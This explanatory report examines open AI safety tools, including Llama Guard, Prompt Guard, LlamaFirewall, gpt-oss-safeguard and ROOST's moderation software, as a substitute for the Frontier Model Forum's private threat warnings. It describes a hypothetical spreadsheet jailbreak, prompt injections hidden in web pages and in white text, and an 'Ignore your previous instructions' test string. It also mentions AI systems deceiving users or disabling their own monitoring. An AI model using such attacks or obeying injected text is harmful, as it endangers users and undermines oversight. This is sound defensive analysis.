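# Open AI safety tools as protection for developers outside the leading companies

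## What would a substitute for a private warning have to do?

Open AI safety tools are models, programs, tests and datasets that anyone may download and use to find or block harmful uses of an AI system. Large AI companies, non-profit groups and universities publish them. For a developer without a big safety department, they can be the main source of threat knowledge, meaning information it could act on about how people attack or misuse AI systems, or how the systems misbehave on their own. Six of the largest companies have a further source, an agreement they signed in March 2025 that lets them warn one another in confidence. Whether published tools can make up for the warnings that other developers miss depends on what a warning does for the company that gets it.

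A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A developer that finds a flaw in its closed model can repair it for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

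Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a chemical weapon, and put further checks around the models. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to comply anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which the six companies exchange warnings, also requires the technique to be reproducible, which rules out a single lucky attempt (*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, 2026).

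A guard model is a separate model that labels the prompts sent to an AI system, or the system's answers, as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known family of guard models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The industry consortium MLCommons runs one called AILuminate, which measures how often a model gives harmful answers. Red-team datasets are published collections of attack prompts or harmful requests that developers use to test or train safeguards. ROOST, a non-profit organisation, distributes free software that online services use to review and moderate content.

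### The exchange among six companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Its early warnings drew on material that members had published. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) describes briefings on several jailbreaks from Anthropic's publications and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. The Forum's role was to make sure that the right researchers at the other firms heard about this material.

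The March 2025 agreement goes further. The Forum and the firms' lawyers spent about a year on its scope and legal protections, and it covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model or its safeguards. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in a model's training data. The second is threats, which the agreement defines narrowly as attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them. A member might share who the attackers are, how they get in, or technical traces that would let another firm recognise them. The third is capabilities of concern, which are abilities of the models that could do large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or autonomous operation.

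The agreement allows members to warn each other, but nothing in the Forum's descriptions of it suggests that they have to, so even a member cannot count on hearing about everything a rival finds.

The Forum has described the first year of exchanges only in outline. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the channel to draft evaluation datasets and guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which either a student or an attacker might ask. A longer brief from May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, credits the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements across the member firms. Neither document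 gives the number of warnings, the delay between discovery and warning, or a worked example. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a member gains from the channel, even if they accept that real material passes through it.

The Forum's May brief is more specific about what a recipient may do with a warning. It lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. Members may use the information to detect threats, evaluate their models, check their own systems for the same vulnerability, strengthen safeguards and monitoring, prepare for incidents, and inform safety research and internal policy. They may also use it in training, for example by generating artificial examples of an attack and fine-tuning a model on them (giving a finished model a further, smaller round of training).

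The list does not include giving a finding to a firm outside the agreement or publishing it. It is unclear whether a member may train its own guard model on shared jailbreaks and later release that model to the public. The list appears to allow the training but does not mention the release. Meta is a party to the agreement and also publishes Llama Guard, but the Forum's public accounts do not mention any warning that was used in an open tool.

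The Frontier Model Forum says the narrow scope is deliberate, because focusing on a few well-defined topics lets the teams that build the fixes talk directly to each other and get information they can use. It argues for legal protection because firms stop being candid once they fear that a disclosure will lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Both arguments are plausible, and both are reasons not to admit a large and varied group of recipients.

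### The developers outside it

An outside developer is anyone who builds or deploys AI models without being party to this exchange. This includes a start-up that downloads an open-weight model, adjusts it and sells a tutoring app, as well as companies that train very large models themselves. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is not a member of the Forum, though xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) includes the Forum's published best practices among its reference points. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have released some of the strongest open-weight models, are also outside the Forum. Not all developers of open-weight models are outsiders, however, since Meta has released such models as a member.

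Few of these developers could join the Forum. According to its *Membership* page, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which the start-up with the tutoring app cannot do. A firm must also publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, have a safety review that can delay or suspend a release, support outside research and evaluation, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

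Chinese laboratories face a different obstacle, because members use the same channel against them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes how the three companies share information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Forum, gave a US House subcommittee a safety argument for this sharing. He said that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that once someone openly releases the copy, malicious actors can use it without those safeguards. If that is right, some of the developers whose missing safeguards matter most to everyone else are also among the least likely to receive a warning. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust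 and export control law allow companies to share, so the law may limit what members share even when they are willing.

In its February update, the Forum announced a pilot with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and it repeated the aim in May. It also wants to share tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish with the wider field, which would require some trusted route to people outside. No new participant has been publicly reported since. In June 2026 Meserole still counted six members, all of them party to the agreement. The Forum's list of *Publications*, which runs to 31 July 2026, has no membership news after the entry of Amazon and Meta. The supporting statements for the Forum's jailbreak severity scale, which Ferreira (2026) covered on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, came from five of the same six companies.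 A pilot could be running without any announcement, but other frontier companies would still be admitted first, and the start-up would have a long wait.

Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, reported in July that more than thirty companies, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, had joined an AI security alliance to build open defensive tools. Sweezy (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*, names Microsoft among the participants, so at least one member has access to the Forum's channel. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that those three companies plan their own standards body, whose remit would include incident reporting. Neither project would open the private exchange to outsiders.

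### Four tests, and one jailbreak that takes two routes

In its May brief the Frontier Model Forum says that managing frontier risks calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". That is a fair description of a good warning, and it yields four questions to ask of any open tool:

- Does the tool carry the content of the finding?
- Does it arrive in time?
- Does it reach those who need it?
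- Can they act on it?

A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a tester at one of the six companies discovers that a model that refuses to give instructions for a dangerous procedure will supply them when asked to fill in the missing entries in a spreadsheet. The tester writes a report containing the spreadsheet template, sixty prompts built on it, and a list of the models on which the prompts worked. The tester guesses that the trick works because the safeguards check each cell separately and find nothing wrong with it, and adds at the end that three customer accounts have already used it.

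The company sends this report to the other five. Engineers at one of them run the sixty prompts against their own model that afternoon, and forty succeed. They search their logs for the template and find an account that has been using it. Then they generate several thousand variations, train their guard model on them, and have the attack mostly blocked within a week. The Forum's list of permitted uses covers each of these steps. The warning contains what the engineers need and arrives soon enough to help, and they have the staff, logs and computing power to act on it, but it reaches only five companies.

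Suppose instead the finding reaches the start-up with the tutoring app through a published tool. Some months later, the publisher of an open guard model comes across spreadsheet attacks, adds examples to the training data and releases a new version, which the start-up installs.

By then, most of the finding's content has been lost. The start-up receives it only as a new guard model that flags spreadsheets of this kind. Its engineer sees the label "unsafe" and perhaps a category from the hazard taxonomy, the fixed list of harms that the guard model recognises. She does not learn that spreadsheet attacks exist, why they work or who has been using them, so she has no reason to check her old logs. A red-team dataset would have given her the prompts themselves, while a benchmark might have given her only a score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, is a public record of safety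 tests, but the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It shows that a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but not which prompts succeeded.

The start-up also seems to have done worse on timing, since its app was exposed for months, though this is not certain. A private warning can come only after somebody has found the attack, whereas a guard model that has learned to recognise dangerous instructions in general might have caught the spreadsheet's completed cells on the first day. If open guard models can do that reliably, outside developers need warnings much less. Otherwise, each new attack begins another period of exposure. Even late protection has some value, because attackers keep using old jailbreaks wherever they still work.

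The main advantage of publishing something is that anyone can get it. The start-up, xAI and a laboratory in Hangzhou can all download the same file without meeting membership criteria or involving lawyers. The attacker can download it too, and can test versions of the spreadsheet against a private copy of the guard model until one gets through. And when a new version of the file is released, it protects only the developers who know about it and install it.

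A small developer may find it easier to act on a finding that comes as a tool than one that comes as a warning. Sixty prompts and a theory about cells are of little use to a company of three engineers that has never trained a guard model, but the company can use a finished one the day it is installed. Large companies do not always turn knowledge into protection either. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four frontier models, measuring what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google is party to the private exchange and xAI is not, so access to warnings had not been enough to protect Gemini. Four models are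 too few to measure what the exchange is worth, and the attacks may have had nothing to do with any finding that members had shared. Still, FAR.AI based the minimum standard it published with the ranking entirely on defences that other developers already run, which suggests that some developers with weaker safeguards lacked known protections more than they lacked news of secret attacks.

Developers of open-weight models face a further difficulty with this last test, even with a private warning. They can retrain the next version of the model to resist the spreadsheet attack and publish a guard model alongside it. But whoever downloads the weights decides whether to run the guard, and can keep using the old version for as long as they like.

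## How do open guard models work?

Meta began publishing safety tools for other developers on 7 December 2023, in a project named Purple Llama. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) says the project aims to "level the playing field" for developers who want to deploy generative AI responsibly. The name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it and a purple team does both. For attack, the first release included CyberSec Eval, a set of tests that measure how often a model suggests insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. For defence, it included the first Llama Guard. Meta promised licences that would allow both research and commercial use.

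The next day, Willison (2023) pointed out that the release mentioned prompt injection only once, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get round content restrictions. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its task. The hidden text need not contain anything that a content filter would flag. For example, "Forward this file to the address below" is harmful only when the wrong person wrote it. Meta later published separate tools for this problem.

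### Llama Guard, step by step

Llama Guard is a language model that classifies conversations. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Their paper, *Llama Guard*, explains why existing software for moderating online posts did not suit chatbots. That software did not distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI system answers. It also enforced a fixed policy, and developers could not retrain it because they could reach it only through another company's servers.

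A developer sends Llama Guard a prompt with four parts. The first states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the AI system's. The second is a numbered list of hazard categories, with a plain description of what each one forbids and allows. The third is the conversation, and the fourth is the format for the answer. Llama Guard then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by the codes of the violated categories.

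In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard model labels the user's question "safe" but the chatbot's answer "unsafe", adding the code for criminal planning. One model can do both checks because only a few words of the prompt change. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to leave out the chatbot's answer when they check a question, but to include the question for context when they check an answer.

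The original Llama Guard had six categories of unsafe content: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta took the opening messages of conversations in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and had an internal Llama model write answers to them, some cooperative and some refusing. Its red team then labelled every prompt and every answer as safe or unsafe, and by category. Meta used three quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs for training and kept the rest for testing.

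That collection is small and uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 about weapons and 89 about suicide and self-harm. Anything else Llama Guard recognises comes from the general text Meta used to train Llama 2.

The team also altered some of the examples during training. In some, they deleted the violated category from the list in the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". In others, they deleted categories that the conversation did not violate. They shuffled the category numbers throughout. They wanted the verdict to depend on the categories in the prompt, so that the developer of a crime-writing app, for example, could remove criminal planning from the list to stop the guard from flagging fictional burglaries.

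The verdict also comes with a score. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it first computes a probability for every token that could come next. The first token of Llama Guard's answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the threshold above which to block. If a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller scores 0.3, the guard lets it through at a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it at 0.2, along with more harmless questions from worried parents. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate (the share of harmful items that the guard flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that it flags).

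Any single result depends on the threshold, so Inan and colleagues used a measure that covers all thresholds, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the catch rate. A perfect guard would score 1. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. On a test set that OpenAI had published, Llama Guard scored 0.847, just below OpenAI's 0.856. On ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service scored 0.588.

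The first result overstates Llama Guard's performance, because the same people labelled the test set and the training data under the same rules. The ToxicChat result is probably closer to what an outside developer would see, although part of the drop in score may come from ToxicChat's different definition of harm.

### What Llama Guard 4 covers

Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) describes the April 2025 release of Llama Guard 4. The model has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor, and judges text and images together. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces Meta's account of how it built the model. Meta started from Llama 4 Scout, in which each token passes through one shared block of parameters and some of sixteen specialised blocks. It removed the specialised blocks and trained the smaller model that remained on the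 data from earlier Llama Guards, plus examples with several images and examples in more languages.

The hazard taxonomy grew from the original six categories to fourteen. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, and Meta added the last one itself.

| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Terrorism, murder, assault, cruelty to animals |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, drug and weapons offences, hacking |
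| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Trafficking, sexual assault, harassment, prostitution |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Content that describes or encourages the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | False statements likely to injure a living person's reputation |
| S6 | Specialised advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; claims that dangerous things are safe |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive personal information that is not public |
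| S8 | Intellectual property | Content that may violate someone's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; powerful explosives |
| S10 | Hate | Content that demeans people for characteristics such as race or religion |
| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement of suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica |
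| S13 | Elections | False information about when, where or how to vote |
| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Attempts to overload or break out of the environment where a model runs code |

All fourteen categories describe harmful content, so there is no code for a jailbreak or any other way of attacking a model. If someone uses a new jailbreak to ask for nerve gas, the guard can still flag it under S9, but only if the request or the answer is still recognisably about nerve gas. The log would then record a question about a chemical weapon, but not the new jailbreak.

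The list is also a poor match for the matters the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn one another about. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have their own category, but apart from the narrow case in S14, hacking appears only as one kind of non-violent crime, next to arson and vandalism. The list omits autonomous operation and misbehaviour by the AI system itself, such as deceiving its user or switching off its own monitoring.

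Meta's published results for Llama Guard 4 are modest. On Meta's in-house test set, it caught 69% of harmful answers in English, with a false alarm rate of 11%. Across seven other languages, it caught 43%, with 3% false alarms. The figures were 41% and 9% for prompts with a single image, and 61% and 9% for prompts with several. All figures are equally weighted averages over the first thirteen categories. NVIDIA's page lists the properties of the test data as undisclosed, so it is unclear how many of the missed answers involved a deliberate attempt to hide something.

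When harmful answers are rare, a false alarm rate of 11% also means that most flagged answers are harmless. If a tutoring app gives 10,000 answers a day and ten of them are harmful, a guard with Meta's figures for English would flag about seven of the harmful answers and about 1,100 harmless ones. Real homework questions may well be easier to judge than Meta's test items, but a small company would still have to test the guard on its own traffic before letting it block anything.

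The developer can use the guard on prompts, answers, or both. Checking the prompt stops a harmful request before it reaches the main model. Checking the answer lets the main model refuse first and can catch harm not visible in the request, such as harmful content in the completed cells of a spreadsheet. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more than checking answers did, but also led to more refusals overall.

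### Tools for attacks on agents

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, sending email or running code. It constantly reads text from strangers, which gives an attacker many places to leave instructions.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes Prompt Guard 2, a pair of very small models, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that look for prompt injections and jailbreaks. The developer passes in a piece of text, without any template or list of categories, and gets back the label "benign" or "malicious" with a score. In Meta's example, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a message that begins "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000. The models can take in only 512 tokens at a time, so the developer has to split longer documents and scan each piece. An earlier version had a separate label for injected instructions, but Meta dropped it,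 so the label no longer shows whether the guard has found an injection or a jailbreak.

Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities", so it contains more knowledge of attack methods than any other open tool in this family. Developers cannot read that knowledge out of the weights, and it is limited to the attacks Meta had collected. Outside measurements of the tool vary widely. The page *prompt guard* in the documentation of the software company Mozilla.ai records a catch rate of 97% on one set of attacks but an F1 score of only 0.24 on another. The F1 score combines precision and the catch rate, and a perfect score is 1.

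LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2 with two other checks. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, present it as a last layer of defence for agents, and Meta uses it in its own products. Suppose a tutoring agent searches the web for help with a student's chemistry homework and opens a page with a hidden line telling it to email the student's records to a stranger. Each check would look at a different stage of what follows:

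- Prompt Guard 2 scans the text of the page before the agent uses it, and may recognise the hidden line as an attack.
- AlignmentCheck uses a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to compare the agent's written reasoning and planned actions with what the user asked for. Emailing records has nothing to do with chemistry homework, so the check should stop the agent.
- CodeShield applies fixed rules to any program that the agent writes. It looks for insecure patterns, such as code that pastes a user's input straight into a database command, where an attacker could slip in commands of their own.

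AlignmentCheck is the most interesting of these for a developer who receives no warnings, because it does not depend on having seen the attack before. It needs only the user's goal and a record of what the agent is doing. But the developer has to run a large second model alongside the agent, and Chennabasappa and colleagues still called the check experimental.

Meta's team tested LlamaFirewall in AgentDojo, an environment where agents carry out everyday tasks while attackers try to divert them. In *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the paper, the education company DeepLearning.AI reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% of the time with it. Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced the rate to 7.5%, according to Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026). In Meta's tests on private datasets, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate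 of 1%, and AlignmentCheck caught 83% with a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

The AgentDojo result is the more useful one because others can repeat the test, and it suggests that combining the checks is worthwhile. As far as the published summaries show, the attacks were not adaptive, meaning nobody had adjusted them to get past LlamaFirewall in particular. Meta's *Llama Protections* warns that no single guard prevents all risks and recommends using several together.

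LlamaFirewall also lets developers add their own scanners. A scanner can be a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches certain strings of text, or a short instruction to a language model. An outside developer who received a warning about an attack could use a scanner to act on it within minutes. For example, an engineer who knew the exact wording of a spreadsheet template that attackers were using could block it with one line, at least until the attackers reworded it.

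### Guards that read a written policy

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard learn most of what they recognise during training. A newer kind of guard takes its rules from a policy that the developer supplies in ordinary language with each request, along with the content to check. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. They write out their reasoning about how the policy applies, then label the content. Someone who disagrees with a label can read the reasoning and correct the policy, although OpenAI cautions that the reasoning may include invented material, such as rules that are not in the policy.

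Both models derive from Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally, so in this case outside developers did get a version of a frontier developer's own safety tool. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by having it label content under various policies, rewarding it for consistent judgements and teaching it to explain them.

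OpenAI's open guard models are not quite as good as the original, Safety Reasoner. *Performance and baseline evaluations*, OpenAI's 2025 technical report on the two models, describes an internal test in which each model had to apply several policies at once. The larger open model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a far bigger general model. The test is hard because an item counts only if the model gets every policy right. A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 47%. On an older public test set, the open models and Safety Reasoner all had F1 scores of about 0.83.

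OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on more complex risks. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. WildGuard, a guard with built-in categories, averaged 86% accuracy across the paper's test sets, against 82% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard and 77% for Llama Guard 4.

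The other drawback is the computing power required. Llama Guard decides in a single token, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard first generates a passage of reasoning. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes runs the check in the background when the user already has an answer. Even so, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches. A start-up can run the smaller open model, which TechInformed notes fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, but may not be able to run it on every message.

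OpenAI gave the gpt-oss-safeguard models no additional biological or cybersecurity data when training them as guards, which was a reason to consider the release safe. A developer who downloads one therefore gets a model that can interpret policies well but has no new knowledge about threats in these fields, two of the areas where private warnings matter most. The developer has to put that knowledge into the policy.

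Most well-known open guards are of the older kind, with built-in categories. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma in this group. Qwen3Guard does allow one adjustment, between a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). NVIDIA's Nemotron family has guards of both kinds, one with a built-in list of categories and one that accepts a developer's own policy.

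A model can read a policy and still fail to apply it correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, asking each model to name exactly the rules that a conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of one another, and in 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions. In the hardest version, the researchers rewrote the policies with invented concepts so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about safety, and the score dropped to 12.9%. Stronger models have come out since, and naming every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to block. Still, the last result suggests that developers who describe a harm unfamiliar to the model in a paragraph may not be able to rely on the guard to enforce it.

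*LPG* (2026) describes a simpler check. Researchers took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and checked whether the model's verdict changed to "safe", as it should. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built specially for reading policies, did so in only 36%. In the rest, it kept flagging conversations that no remaining rule forbade, presumably because it had been trained to treat such content as bad. The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, but the results suggest that developers should test every edit to a policy rather than assume it will change the model's behaviour.

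A guard model does not need to be very large to read a policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents guards with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that check agents' recorded behaviour against a numbered list of rules. Developers write the rules themselves, so the numbers have no fixed meaning. The version with 4 billion parameters judged 89% of cases correctly on one benchmark and 72% on another. AdaGuard also keeps the policy and the record in separate parts of the prompt and marks the record as untrusted, which should make the guard less likely to mistake hostile text for a rule.

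### When a new harm appears

Suppose students learn that their school marks essays with an AI system. Some ask the start-up's tutoring app to write a line, in white text on a white background, that tells the marking system to award full marks. None of Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories clearly covers this request.

If the start-up relies on a guard with built-in categories, the thorough solution is to retrain it. An engineer collects a few hundred such requests, along with similar but harmless ones, such as a computing teacher's request for a lesson on prompt injection. She labels them, fine-tunes the guard, chooses a new threshold, checks that the guard still catches messages about self-harm, and replaces the old weights. Otherwise she waits for Meta to retrain it. Suleymanov and colleagues call the delay between a new safety requirement and updated weights the "alignment lag".

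Llama Guard takes its categories from the prompt, so the engineer can add a fifteenth as a shortcut. In a similar experiment on OpenAI's test set, Inan and colleagues raised Llama Guard's score from 0.837 to 0.847 by using OpenAI's category names and descriptions, and to 0.872 by also adding a few examples for each category. But those categories were mostly about hate, sex, violence and self-harm, which Llama Guard had already learned. The experiment shows that a prompt can shift the boundaries of familiar harms, but it is weaker evidence that a prompt can make the guard detect a harm missing from its training.

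With gpt-oss-safeguard, the engineer edits the policy and leaves the model's weights unchanged. She writes that the guard should flag any request for text, including hidden text, meant to influence software that marks student work, but should allow general questions about how such software works. She tests the new policy on a few dozen saved messages, narrows one sentence that is too broad, and puts the policy into use the same day.

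A week later, a student pastes in a spreadsheet with a column headed "footer" and asks the app to fill in the empty cells. No single cell mentions marking, but read from top to bottom, the cells form the same instruction to the marking system. The policy still clearly forbids this, but the guard can apply it only if it recognizes that the cells belong together, and the policy's description of the harm doesn't help it do that. A guard that reasons well may detect the trick anyway. If it doesn't, the engineer can add a sentence telling the guard to read the cells of a table as continuous text, but only after she learns of the trick. Adding the sentence is far quicker than retraining.

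## What does ROOST provide, and for whom?

After a guard model flags a message, someone may have to review it, decide whether to close the account, record the reason and, in some cases, report a crime. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) gives away software for these tasks. It launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with money from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) put the initial funding at $27 million, while ROOST's launch letter put it at $28 million. Google and OpenAI, which both take part in the private exchange of warnings, therefore help pay for tools that outsiders use.

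ROOST argues that large platforms can write their own safety software, while small ones have to buy it or do without. Those that buy it can lose it suddenly. In 2018 Twitter acquired Smyte, a start-up whose service scanned other companies' uploads for abuse and spam, and cut off Smyte's customers half an hour after announcing the deal. Discord, one of those customers, had to build a replacement. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same tools but kept them proprietary. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, had heard from many engineers who wrote the same tools from scratch at one employer after another.

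ROOST does not tell platforms what to allow. Each one still writes its own rules.

### Osprey, Coop and the Model Community

Osprey is a rules engine, a program that checks each event on a service, such as a new account or a message, against conditions the staff have written. A rule might suspend any account less than an hour old that sends the same link to fifty strangers. Discord donated the code, and ROOST lists Discord, Bluesky and Matrix as users. Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day. It can detect patterns across many accounts, which helps investigators find people working together, whereas a guard model usually reads one conversation at a time.

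Coop is the tool people use to review what the automated checks have flagged. It began as Cove, a commercial moderation service whose customers included Notion. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), ROOST acquired the technology in July 2025 with money from philanthropic donors, then rebuilt it so that other organisations could run it on their own servers. An early version came out in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. Coop sorts flagged items into queues, shows reviewers the context, carries out their decisions and keeps a record. It can also send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material from online services.

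Coop's users include newsrooms, fan communities, chat apps, non-profits and large companies. One of them, which itself has tens of millions of users, estimates that Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. ROOST does not know how many users Coop has, because anyone can run it without telling ROOST. ROOST (2026) counted 2,057 unique cloners of Coop's code up to mid-September but only 942 unique visitors to the code's page, so automated systems probably made many of the copies.

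When version 1.0 came out, Coop and Osprey still ran separately. ROOST wants to connect them, so that a reviewer in Coop can see what Osprey has flagged and the reviewer's decisions can improve Osprey's rules.

The ROOST Model Community gathers open classifiers from other organisations. It includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a developer's policy and which ROOST helped to release. Mistral contributed Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter classifier for text and images, and Roblox contributed Sentinel, which looks for the most serious risks in large volumes of chat. PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi, also reads a developer's policy. It returns scores for several categories in one pass, so it should be much cheaper to run than gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning first.

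### One flagged message at Kyodo

Kyodo is a messaging platform whose users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years. Its safety team has six reviewers. Before adopting Coop, the team filed every report to NCMEC by hand and used a home-made system that could group reports only by user. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes the new system.

Suppose a Kyodo user sends a message that sexualises a child. The app submits the message to the Coop server, which queues it for a background program to check with OpenAI's Moderation API. This service runs on OpenAI's computers and looks for harmful content in text and images. Coop then applies Kyodo's rules, which can act on the message at once or send it to a queue for human review, according to ROOST's *User Guide*. A reviewer looks at the context and decides what to do. If the reviewer confirms the abuse, Coop sends the report to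 NCMEC.

In one week Kyodo handled about 5,600 cases, 99 of them automatically because they matched known chatbots. If all six reviewers worked five days, each dealt with about 180 cases a day. Kyodo also sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks. It pays $260 a month, all of it for servers and other infrastructure.

ROOST says these 19 threats would otherwise have gone undetected, but it offers no comparison with the old system and does not say which check flagged them. The evidence that Coop made reporting faster is stronger than the evidence that it improved detection. The Moderation API would not be enough for abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns developers that the API's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

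Coop itself contains little knowledge of threats, and Kyodo relies on OpenAI's closed moderation service for much of it. Kyodo gets any improvements to the service without installing anything, but it cannot inspect the service and has to send it content to check. Sending that content to OpenAI is hard to reconcile with ROOST's statement that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's systems.

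In *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Khan (2025) worried that small developers and non-profits might lack the expertise to adapt such tools. Kyodo did struggle at first, partly because Coop's documentation was incomplete, but members of the ROOST community helped the team find its errors. Musubi also offers a hosted version of Coop for organisations that do not want to run it themselves.

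### A free classifier that outsiders cannot download

Many online services look for child sexual abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known images. It works even if someone has resized or compressed the file, but it cannot find new images. To find those, a service needs a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. Generative AI has made such classifiers more important because it produces new images whose fingerprints are not yet on any list.

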